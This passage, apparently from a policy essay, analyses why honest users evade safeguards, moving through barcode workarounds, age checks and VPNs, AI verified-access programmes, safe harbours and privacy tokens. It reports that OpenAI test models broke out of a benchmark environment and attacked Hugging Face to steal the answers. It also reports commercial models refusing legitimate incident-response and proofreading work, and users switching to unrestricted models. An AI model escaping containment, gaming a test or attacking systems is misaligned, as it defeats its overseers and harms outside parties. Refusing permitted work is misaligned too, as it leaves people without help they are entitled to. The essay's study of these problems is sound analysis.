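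Legitimacy theory also has a problem with cause and effect. In a 1988 telephone survey that Nadler discusses, some Americans had heard of a friend, neighbour or colleague who had to pay more tax than they supposedly owed. These people thought the tax laws less fair and were more inclined to cheat. The stories may have put them off paying, but people who already planned to cheat may also have been readier to believe the stories. Mullen and Nadler's pen study further complicates the theory, because fair trial procedures made no significant difference to who kept a pen. But so few pens went missing that the study could easily have failed to detect a difference.

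The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of music piracy. Copying might have come to seem normal because music fans saw their friends sharing files, or because they resented the locks on music they had bought. Feldman and Nadler (2005), in *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms*, ran an experiment on which features of copyright law influence how acceptable people find file sharing. But opinion can also shape law. Bilz and Nadler, in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, ask whether people clean up after their dogs because cities require it, or whether cities began to require it because people already expected it. They think influence probably runs both ways.

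Behaviour can shape opinion too. In surveys that Nadler cites, people who see an offence as less wrong are more likely to admit committing it. This could be because tolerant attitudes lead to piracy, or because people who already copy music tell themselves that it is harmless. Enforcement can also make an offence look normal. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that a well-publicised crackdown on tax cheats may lead people to think that everyone cheats, and lawsuits against file sharers could have had the same effect.

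The two explanations call for different remedies. If people lose respect for safeguards because they see others evading them, keeping evasion out of view would protect that respect even when a particular rule is bad. If they lose respect because a rule is unfair, the designer has to fix the rule, and punishing the people who evade it could erode respect further.

### From harmless habits to harmful ones

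Hospitals provide a well-documented case of habitual evasion. Many require nurses to scan the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband so that a computer can check that they match. *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles, 2008) used observation, interviews and records of overridden alerts to study how nurses got round these checks.

Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* reports that researchers analysed nearly 308,000 medication administrations and identified 31 causes of workarounds. Some barcodes were missing or unreadable, batteries failed and wireless connections dropped out. In other cases the equipment worked but didn't suit the order in which nurses worked, so they skipped or rearranged steps. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a newer observational study that still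 found widespread difficulties.

Bypassing barcode scans of medication can hurt patients. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) reports that barcode checks can cut medication errors by 65% to 86%, but it also describes errors that happened after staff used workarounds or overrode alerts. A nurse who skips the scan usually has the right drug, so nothing goes wrong and the shortcut becomes routine. When she does pick up the wrong drug, there is no scan to catch the mistake.

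In this case a harmless habit leads to harm without eroding anyone's norms. The nurse cares about her patient as much as before, and has only lost the protection of the check. Similarly, a programmer used to dismissing a coding tool's mistaken warnings could dismiss a correct one. But Koppel and colleagues did not test whether nurses who bypassed the scanner became careless about other rules, such as washing their hands. The causes they found, such as flat batteries, suggest that the workarounds came mostly from bad equipment and planning.

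*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) comes closer to testing whether habits change attitudes. In its laboratory experiments, people who saw someone break a norm in one situation became more likely to break norms in another, especially if the two norms seemed similar. The effect could also reach quite different norms if the observers had first had a chance to break the original norm themselves. Breaking rules may therefore make people more open to bad examples. The role of similarity suggests that someone who has got past one chatbot's filter is more likely to try to get past another's than to falsify a safety record.

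Some evidence also suggests that the effect stops when the stakes rise. Keuschnigg and Wolbring repeated the lost-letter experiment in Munich with €5, €10 or €100 showing through the envelope, and sometimes left wrecked bicycles nearby as a sign of disorder. The bicycles encouraged theft when the envelope held €5, but not when it held €100. Keuschnigg and Wolbring think that people take cues from their surroundings when little is at stake and consider the consequences when a lot is. The study tested each sum on only 180 passers-by, so it could have missed a modest effect at €100. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a user who tricks a chatbot into telling a rude joke will go on to ask for help getting a weapon.

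Practice could also make harmful evasion easier by teaching people how to do it. An experienced evader who later wants to cause harm will already have some of the skills. But someone can have those skills and still respect safeguards as much as anyone else.

### How to test it on AI safeguards

None of these experiments involved an AI safeguard, so they are evidence only by analogy that honest evasion erodes norms around AI. Grosse and Ebert's survey doesn't show whether people who had tried to get past a refusal respected other safeguards less afterwards.

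A direct test could build on the design that Goerg and colleagues used. Researchers would ask adults to complete a harmless task with a chatbot whose filter gets in the way, and would vary three things at random:

- whether the block has a sensible reason or seems arbitrary
- whether the participant learns that other people got round it
- whether she can get round it herself

Everyone would then use a second, apparently unrelated tool with a different safeguard, such as a limit that protects another participant's bonus. Evading this limit would earn a participant a little money at the other's expense, so the researchers could observe harmful evasion without real danger. A further group would use only the second tool, providing the neutral comparison that Nadler's first experiment lacked.

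If people copy evasion, those who learned about other evaders should evade the second safeguard more often. If unfairness causes evasion, an arbitrary block should make people more likely to evade the second safeguard, even if they saw no evasion and had no way around the first filter. If habit matters, those who could get around the first filter should be more likely to evade the second safeguard. The researchers would have to count everyone who had that opportunity, whether or not they took it, because people who take it may have cared less about rules from the start.

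The study would need to be much larger than Mullen and Nadler's. Suppose 10% of people normally evade the second safeguard. Researchers would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. They should also test the participants again some weeks later, because an effect that fades within an hour would not amount to erosion.

An AI company could run a more realistic version with its own users. It could give a new classifier that makes fewer mistakes to a random half of accounts first, then count how often each half tries to get past the company's other, unchanged filters over the next few months. If users with the better classifier made fewer attempts, that would be good evidence that mistaken blocks had been reducing users' respect for the other safeguards.

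## Leaving for tools without safeguards

Displacement is the movement of users to tools with weaker safeguards or none. An AI company can't detect it by counting attempts to get past its filters. Someone who switches chatbots breaks no rule, so displacement often isn't evasion, but it can matter more for safety than evasion does. A user who rewords a blocked request is still on a service that can log her requests, warn her, ban her or learn from her complaint. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, no company can do any of that, and she won't notice if the first company later fixes the filter that made her leave.

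### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal server clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, caught the intrusion. The responders had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions what the agent had really damaged, which actions were decoys and which credentials it had touched. They first tried leading commercial models. Their requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model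 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. With it, they did in hours what would usually take days.

The switch also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company, so Hugging Face might have had reason to use its own model even if the commercial ones had answered its requests. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

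At that point Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers and attacked it to steal them.

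OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR found that about 700 agents had attacked over six days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

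Hugging Face's disclosure contrasted its own blocked work with an attacker "bound by no usage policy". The attacker had no safeguards because its developer had turned them off, and the public could not get the model that did most of the damage. The incident therefore doesn't show that a criminal could have done the same with an open-weight model. It is better evidence that safeguards can block defenders, since they would have blocked the same log if a criminal gang had produced it.

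### A block on work that the rules allow

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name the models that refused. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable and quotes the engineers' complaint that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

Anthropic classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, so by its own standard the block was probably a mistake. The log's content likely triggered it, because the classifiers also check what a model reads, and a record of an attack contains a lot of material that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as commands for controlling hacked computers. The responders couldn't remove this material first because they needed the model to explain it.

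By October 2026 Anthropic had partly addressed this problem with a verification programme for defenders, although malware analysis on its general models could still trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a two-day target for reviewing applications to do defensive work, and warns that approved users may still be blocked at times. The attack actions that Hugging Face recovered spanned about four and a half days, so a company that applied only after discovering such an attack could lose much of the time it had to respond. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the attack.

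### How security firms responded

Security companies took the incident as a reason to depend less on any one AI provider. *The safety penalty* (2026), by Bianco of Cisco's security research group Talos, is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Bianco advises defenders to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback that won't. He also points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting open-weight models. Most organisations would have had to go back to analysing the attack by hand, which is slower but doesn't involve moving to a tool without safeguards.

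Some vendors are building the ability to switch AI models into their products. TechTarget reports that the Agentic SOC Alliance, a 15-member group of security vendors formed in July, has proposed a design that makes it easy to replace one model with another. ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, told TechTarget that many models had refused to help its staff investigate an attack on a Windows vulnerability in a lab exercise, and that one major model had refused throughout.

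Cisco and ExtraHop both sell security products, so they gain if customers see refusals as a problem that needs a product. Vendors also have reasons unrelated to refusals for using several models. Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that different models found largely different ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes more modestly that defenders shouldn't assume their tools will work on real attack material.

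Automatic switching weakens every model's safeguards, because a request fails only if all the models refuse it. The three models that the student defenders used in Campbell and colleagues' study refused 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6% of requests. If a product tried three models with those refusal rates in turn, and the refusals were independent, about 0.13% of requests would go unanswered. The real share would be higher, because models tend to refuse the same kinds of material, but the most permissive model would still largely determine what gets through. Attackers can build the same kind of product.

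### Whether looser safeguards would help attackers

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, concluded that American models should do whatever Chinese models do "without issue". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models. He praised them because defenders can use them "without asking anyone's permission". The independent developer Simon Willison has less at stake, and in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) he too suspects that limits on defenders make everyone less safe. He adds that Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread his article about the incident and passed it to a weaker model.

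The case against looser safeguards is that attackers can pose as defenders, as the Chinese espionage group did to get Claude's help. A request to explain a piece of malware may look the same whether it comes from the victim or the author.

This objection is much stronger for some tasks than for others. A model that writes a new exploit gives an attacker something he didn't have, while one that explains a log of past attacks mostly describes commands that someone has already used. Anthropic sees "little-to-no chance for abuse" in its benign category. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a good reason to stop blocking log analysis, but it gives little support to Sacks's broader proposal. A Chinese model may write exploits on request but write worse ones than an American model could, in which case lifting the American model's safeguards would help attackers.

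Governments could also try to stop users from leaving by banning the models they would switch to. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, objects that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. Criminals could ignore such a ban and keep using copies they had already downloaded, so it would probably restrict defenders more than attackers.

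### Age checks on adult websites

Age checks on pornography sites provide a natural experiment in how often blocked users leave, which one company's experience can't show. Louisiana began requiring the checks in January 2023. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 US states had such laws in force by January 2026, and the Supreme Court had upheld Texas's by six votes to three. Sixteen states explicitly require government-issued identification, which gives adults who value their privacy a reason to avoid the check.

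Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to study what people did next. They compared each state that passed a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one that stands in for what would otherwise have happened. Three months after the laws passed, searches had changed as follows:

| What people searched for | Change |
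|---|---|
| The main site that complied | −51% |
| The main site that didn't comply | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |

The team had registered its method in advance, and the results held up when it varied the details of the analysis. It also found that searches for these sites closely tracked visits to them between 2020 and 2025. But that relationship may weaken once people use VPNs, because someone who appears to be in another state may not be counted in her own state's search figures, even if her habits haven't changed. The percentages also have different bases, so they don't show how many people moved from one site to the other.

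Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used records of individuals' browsing, which are better suited to that question. They found that prominent sites, including Pornhub, had responded to the laws by restricting access for everyone in the state, so even adults willing to prove their age could be shut out. The study traces what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

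| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

The restrictions affected only 50 of the 100 hours. Of those 50, 60% continued through VPNs, 20% moved to other sites and 20% stopped. Measured in hours, evasion was therefore three times as common as moving to another site, even though free alternatives were easy to reach. Time on the unrestricted sites rose 20%, from 50 hours to 60, much less than the 48.1% rise in searches for the main one. People may have searched for an unfamiliar site a few times without spending long on it.

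Most of the adults who used VPNs were honest evaders, because the laws exist to protect children. The 10% fall in total viewing is also weak evidence of whether the laws achieved that aim. If children accounted for five of the original 100 hours, the total could have fallen by ten hours whether the laws stopped all of their viewing or none of it.

### VPNs in the United Kingdom

Britain has required age checks for online pornography since 25 July 2025, under the Online Safety Act. VPN apps rose to the top of Apple's UK download chart within days. The rankings show wide interest in VPNs, but not how many people kept using them, or whether the users were adults protecting their privacy or children avoiding the check.

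The government later considered restricting VPNs to enforce its new social media rules for teenagers. *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government abandoned the idea in July 2026, after its research found that children used VPNs for privacy rather than to get round age checks. It made the platforms responsible for enforcing the rules instead.

If the research is right, a VPN restriction would mainly have taken a privacy tool from people who weren't trying to evade anything. But a VPN that makes a child appear to be abroad may get her past the age check even if she doesn't intend that. TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act* asks whether the ban on social media for under-16s could lead the government to target VPNs again.

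### What a safeguard achieves when people can leave

Displacement reduces the value of a safeguard, but rarely to zero. Suppose a safeguard blocks a group of attackers. A share g of them give up, and the rest move to another tool, where they succeed s times as often as they would have on the original. If those who give up would have succeeded as often as the others, the share of successful attacks that the safeguard prevents is:

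g + (1 − g)(1 − s)

If 30% of attackers give up and the other 70% switch to a tool that works 80% as well, the safeguard prevents 44% of the successful attacks. If that tool works equally well, the safeguard prevents only 30%. For honest users, the same calculation gives the share of useful work lost.

Open-weight AI models have safeguards, but Uren (2026) notes that people can remove them quickly. These models are less capable than the best AI models, though that may change. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most capable ones. The report examined Chinese models from mid-April, and Uren considers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, a significant advance on them.

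Skill and money also matter. Bianco says that most security teams can't realistically build and run a leading model themselves, and an attacker working alone will often have the same problem. A lone attacker can pay someone else to run an open-weight model, but that service may keep records or cheat them. A skilled group with its own machines doesn't have this problem. Bianco says that state-sponsored attackers who were banned by AI companies moved to models they ran themselves.

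A safeguard that delays attackers by only a few months can still be useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers have anything as good. But this works only if the safeguards allow defenders to do those repairs and searches. A defender who has to switch to an open-weight model is set back by the same four to seven months as the attacker.

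## Telling honest users apart

Verified access loosens safeguards for people who have proved who they are or what they do, so a blocked defender who gets it has less reason to switch to an open-weight model. It can also make evasion a stronger sign of malice, because honest users with access no longer need to evade anything. But it works only if getting access is easy for honest users and hard for malicious ones. Economists use the term "screening" for sorting people by such a difference.

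### When the two groups separate

Suppose, using invented figures, that looser safeguards are worth $300 to an honest security tester and $1,000 to an attacker, compared with the best each could do without them. Each applies for them if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, which include time, paperwork, lost privacy and the risk of getting caught.

| What the company requires | Cost to the tester | Cost to the attacker | Who applies |
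|---|---|---|---|
| A ticked box | $0 | $0 | Both |
| A $500 fee | $500 | $500 | Only the attacker |
| Identity and proof of past work | $100 | $1,500 | Only the tester |
| The same, once attackers can buy approved accounts | $100 | $400 | Both |
| Identity, proof of past work and months of review | $600 | $2,500 | Neither |

The two groups separate in the third row. Where both apply, the company learns nothing from an application. The fee has the worst result because attackers gain more from access than testers do, so a uniform price drives out testers first. If b is the benefit of access and c is the burden of applying, the company needs c < b for honest users and c > b for malicious ones.

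The benefits depend on what else is available. If a new open-weight model reduced the tester's benefit from $300 to $80, she would no longer spend $100 on applying, even though the company had changed nothing.

Honest users also differ from one another. Suppose 100 people evade a safeguard, of whom 90 are honest and ten are malicious. Sixty of the honest users work for companies and would pay $100 to apply, while the other 30 are freelancers and would pay $400. If only the 60 apply and stop evading, the malicious share of the remaining evaders rises from 10% to 25%. The company running the safeguard has fewer people to investigate, but each freelancer now looks more suspicious, although her behavior hasn't changed.

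### Checking who someone is

OpenAI's programme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak Access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February with automated identity checks and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates the current tiers, Blue and Red, to August.

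An individual needs a paid plan, a hardware security key (a small device that confirms who is logging in) and an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the check includes a government ID. With Blue access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models refuse less security work, but the Astra model keeps its standard safeguards. Red access reduces refusals on Astra too, and lets organisations use specialised cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and works only from approved internet addresses.

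Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which loosen the safeguards on recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. Anthropic describes them as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
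| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

The requirements differ in how well they separate honest users from criminals. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a professional accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability to the public catalogue. An established firm already has such evidence, while a criminal would have to do real defensive work to get it. Submitting a photo ID takes an honest applicant a few minutes. A criminal can use someone else's, but if he uses his own, he leaves evidence for the police. A hardware key is meant to stop a criminal from taking over an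 account that someone else got approved. It costs everyone the same and is no evidence of intent.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. It gives them Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and keeps the safeguards in other fields. Anthropic set it up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was inviting life scientists to apply.

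In August Anthropic also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to research labs, whose heads had to verify their position at a university or non-profit institute. But the biologists among them still had to use Opus models. Proof that someone runs a real laboratory is weak evidence that a particular experiment is safe.

The clearest public figures on admissions concern Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April to give selected defenders its most capable model. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the project began with about 50 organisations. A programme of about 200 partners can protect important software, but it can't remove much of the cover that honest users' evasion gives attackers, because most honest security workers are outside it. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that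 it intended to extend similar abilities to many more organisations through the Cyber Verification Program.

A designer can also reduce what an attacker would gain from admission. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can direct the model themselves. The company therefore lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos without giving them access to the model. They receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested repairs, but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. In the invented example, this might cut the attacker's benefit from $1,000 to $200, so that even a modest check would keep him out. The scanning service doesn't help a penetration tester, who needs the exploit.

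### What applicants object to

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product the engineer was responsible for. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then its safeguards stopped the work. The engineer considered the verification programme but objected to waiting several days, handing over a passport or ID card, giving up any exemption from data retention, and perhaps being turned down anyway. The engineer used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to prove that the problem existed and help fix it.

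The engineer's decision makes sense given how little approval was worth to someone who could get the same help elsewhere that day. A firm that tests its customers' systems every week would benefit from the same paperwork many times over. A programme that reviews people in advance will always suit regular users better than someone who needs help once.

The complaint about data retention was largely right for most of 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* said that organisations with zero data retention weren't eligible. By July, Anthropic was advising some of them to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page for a coding tool, says that zero retention is off for requests to the verified versions of Claude. Anthropic now lets organisations keep zero retention for internal work if they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos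 models. Other applicants still have to accept retention, at least until they can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

Individuals can get only Anthropic's lowest access tier, so a freelance penetration tester can't do her main work under her own name. To get a higher tier, a small testing firm without an accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two testers with professional certificates, and recent evidence of work for a client. A freelancer working alone can't meet the two-tester requirement, even if she is as honest as a large firm's employees.

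Foreign applicants face obstacles that better evidence can't remove. OpenAI's programme is unavailable in some regions. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These are reasonable concerns about where the abilities might end up, but they don't measure the applicant's honesty, so an honest researcher can be refused because of the country she works in.

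Mistakes are also hard to contest. OpenAI removed some individual members' access because of its own technical error, apologised, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

Some of these costs are falling. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion to give people who protect essential services subsidised access, training and technical help. If only verified defenders can get the subsidies, they should improve screening by lowering costs for honest users but not for attackers. A hospital may still have no one with time to apply.

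### Exemptions for a lawful purpose

The US ban on getting past digital locks, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, takes a different approach. It exempts certain purposes, and nobody has to register before acting on them. Every three years the government decides which purposes qualify:

1. The Copyright Office invites petitions for new exemptions and for the renewal of old ones.
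2. Supporters and opponents submit evidence, and the office holds hearings on disputed proposals.
3. The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation.
4. The Librarian of Congress makes the final decision, and the exemptions last until the next round.

Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban on bypassing digital locks is hindering lawful uses, or probably will in the next three years. In 2006, a year after the Sony BMG affair, the Librarian of Congress allowed people to bypass locks on CDs to test or correct the security flaws that such locks created. A broader exemption for security research followed in 2015.

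Once an exemption exists, an honest user can rely on it without applying, showing her passport or waiting. But an attacker can claim the same purpose just as easily, and nobody checks the claim unless a dispute reaches a court. The screening therefore depends on conditions that honest people can meet more easily than attackers. To qualify, security researchers must work in good faith, in a setting designed to avoid harm to the public, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Researchers would do most of this anyway, but attackers would have to give up the attack to comply.

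The exemptions permit a person to get past a lock but don't permit anyone to sell or distribute tools for doing so, a gap that affects less technical users. A blind reader, for example, may have the right to unlock her e-book but no lawful way to buy the software she needs.

In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption for research on whether generative AI is trustworthy, including tests for bias and harmful output. The existing exemption covers security flaws, and a racist answer might not count as one. The Register recognised that the research was valuable but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. In the Register's view, the obstacles researchers described, such as losing their accounts, came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

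This reasoning is fairly persuasive. Someone who owns a locked CD needs only legal permission to open it, but someone testing a chatbot also needs the company to keep giving her access. An exemption would not have stopped the company from closing her account. The refusal still left researchers uncertain about which tests the ban covers, and the next set of exemptions isn't due until October 2027.

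### Safe harbours for testing AI

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts. They argued that the companies' own programmes for outside researchers were no substitute, because these programmes admitted too few kinds of people and let the companies control who could examine them.

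Whether the legal promise protects a researcher depends on what she did. She would have to follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws and avoid harming anyone. Requiring her to report the flaw is useful because reporting takes an honest researcher an hour or two, while an attacker who reports a flaw can no longer use it once the company has fixed it. The requirement works less well if the company is slow to fix flaws, because an attacker could report one on Monday, use it until Friday and then point to the report as a defense.

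The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company's automated systems may suspend an account long before anyone knows whether the user will submit a report. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Advance approval by a university brings back an identity check, but the company whose product is being tested no longer decides who passes.

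Some of this has since developed without a change in the law. Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way to share reports with every company a flaw affects. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour that AI companies can adopt for good-faith testing. The safe harbour binds only the companies that adopt it, so a researcher whose test involves two companies' systems needs it from both.

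### Tokens that don't name their holder

An honest user may be willing to prove that she qualifies but not to reveal who she is. Privacy Pass, which Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues described in 2018, lets her do this. They designed it for Tor and VPN users, who have to solve a puzzle on one website after another. With Privacy Pass, a user solves one puzzle and receives a batch of tokens to use on other sites.

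The difficulty is to stop the issuer from recognising its own tokens later. In the original design it works like this:

1. The user's browser picks a random number t and converts it into a point T on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which multiplying is easy and undoing the multiplication is practically impossible without the multiplier.
2. The browser picks a second random number r and sends the issuer only the product rT. This hides T, because any point could have produced the same product with a different r.
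3. The user passes the check. The issuer multiplies what it received by its secret key k and returns krT, with a proof that it used the same key as for everyone else.
4. The browser removes r, which leaves kT. This is the token, and only the issuer could have made it.
5. To spend the token, the browser reveals t and proves that it knows kT. The issuer recalculates kT from t, checks that they match and records t so that nobody can spend it twice.

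The issuer saw rT at the start and t at the end, but can't connect the two. The proof in the third step stops a dishonest issuer from using a different key for each user and recognising users by their keys.

A token proves only what the issuer checked. In the original system, the issuer checked that the user had solved a puzzle, which a criminal can also do or pay others to do. A stricter issuer, such as a professional body, could confirm that someone is a qualified security tester and give her 20 tokens a day. An AI company could accept them without learning which tester was asking. An attacker who wanted to send 2,000 requests a day would need the allowances of 100 testers, while a tester who sends 15 would need only her own.

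This arrangement would also stop the company from linking a user's requests, so it couldn't spot an attack spread over many requests or ban the attacker. The tokens would suit occasional questions better than long projects. The user would also need to send her requests without a named account or credit card, or the company could still identify her.

### Proving that money isn't stolen

Privacy Pools applies a similar idea to people's past conduct. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can trace payments between addresses. Some people, including thieves, hide their transactions by putting money into a shared pool and withdrawing it to a new address. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned one such pool, Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used, and honest users lost it too. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

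Buterin, Illum and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance*, proposed a pool in which honest users can distance themselves from the thieves:

1. Ann picks a secret number, deposits one coin and publishes a code calculated from the number. Everyone can see that the deposit is hers.
2. Someone who tracks thefts publishes a list of the deposits that don't come from any known theft.
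3. Ann later asks the pool to pay a new address. She supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Hers shows that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits on the list, but not which one.
4. She also publishes a second code calculated from her secret. The pool checks that nobody has used it before and pays out, so she can't withdraw the same coin twice.

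Suppose 100 people have each deposited one coin, and five of the coins were stolen. Ann can prove that hers is among the other 95 and give up very little privacy, because someone guessing which deposit was hers has a 1 in 95 chance instead of 1 in 100. The thieves can't produce that proof, so the stolen coins are hard to spend if shops and exchanges require it. Buterin and colleagues call this a separating equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest users choose differently and so reveal which they are.

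How well this method tells honest users from dishonest ones depends on the list. A thief who deposits and withdraws before anyone notices the theft gets the same proof as Ann, so the list's publisher should wait a few days before adding new deposits. A publisher could also leave out an innocent person by mistake or a government's critics on purpose. Users can choose a different list, but that helps only if the people they want to pay accept it.

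AI companies have no equivalent of the public ledger, which lets anyone trace a stolen coin. A request for an exploit comes with no record of its purpose. A company could let users prove that they aren't someone it has banned, without saying who they are. That would keep out known offenders who return under new names, but not first-time attackers.

### Stolen, borrowed and missing credentials

Any credential can end up with someone who didn't earn it. Attackers already steal API keys, and a key with looser safeguards is worth more. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. Until then, members have to replace them at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one. Some precautions also make access harder for honest users. An OpenAI member who loses her hardware keys and other sign-in methods must wait 48 hours, and without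 a recovery key she may lose the account permanently.

Approved users may also lend their access to others. Both companies try to discourage this. Anthropic's Red Team members need a separate approval before they do security work for customers, and if an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Under OpenAI's terms, most customers must cover other people's losses if someone misuses their credentials, without the usual cap on liability. A large firm will control its accounts carefully in response, but a small one may decide not to apply.

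Insiders are harder to screen because they can pass the checks without lying. A tester with a clean record can later be bribed or fall out with her employer, and she already has permission to write exploits. Her misuse would look like her normal work, so verified access may hide her better than being one of many honest evaders would. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers, but these cover only past conduct. It relies on monitoring to catch later misuse, so it wants to keep data that many applicants would prefer it didn't. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

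Verification can also harm people who never apply. Once most honest users have a credential, those without one look suspicious, as the freelancers did in the invented example. Some have good reasons to stay unverified. A researcher may live in an excluded country, fear what her government would do with a list of security experts, or object to giving a company her passport. Privacy Pools creates the same pressure, because a withdrawal made without a proof starts to look like one made by a thief.

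A company can reasonably refuse its riskiest functions to honest users who lack a credential, since it can't tell them from attackers. It has much less reason to count the missing credential against them when deciding whom to investigate or ban. Even after the 60 company employees left the group of evaders, three-quarters of those who remained were honest.

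## Giving honest users less reason to evade

Verified access helps only the people a company approves. A designer can also change the safeguard itself so that honest users have less reason to evade it. Users don't need to show a passport to benefit from this change, and it can help a freelancer as much as a large firm. Factories offer useful evidence because workers often bypass the safety guards on their machines.

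### Guards that get in the way
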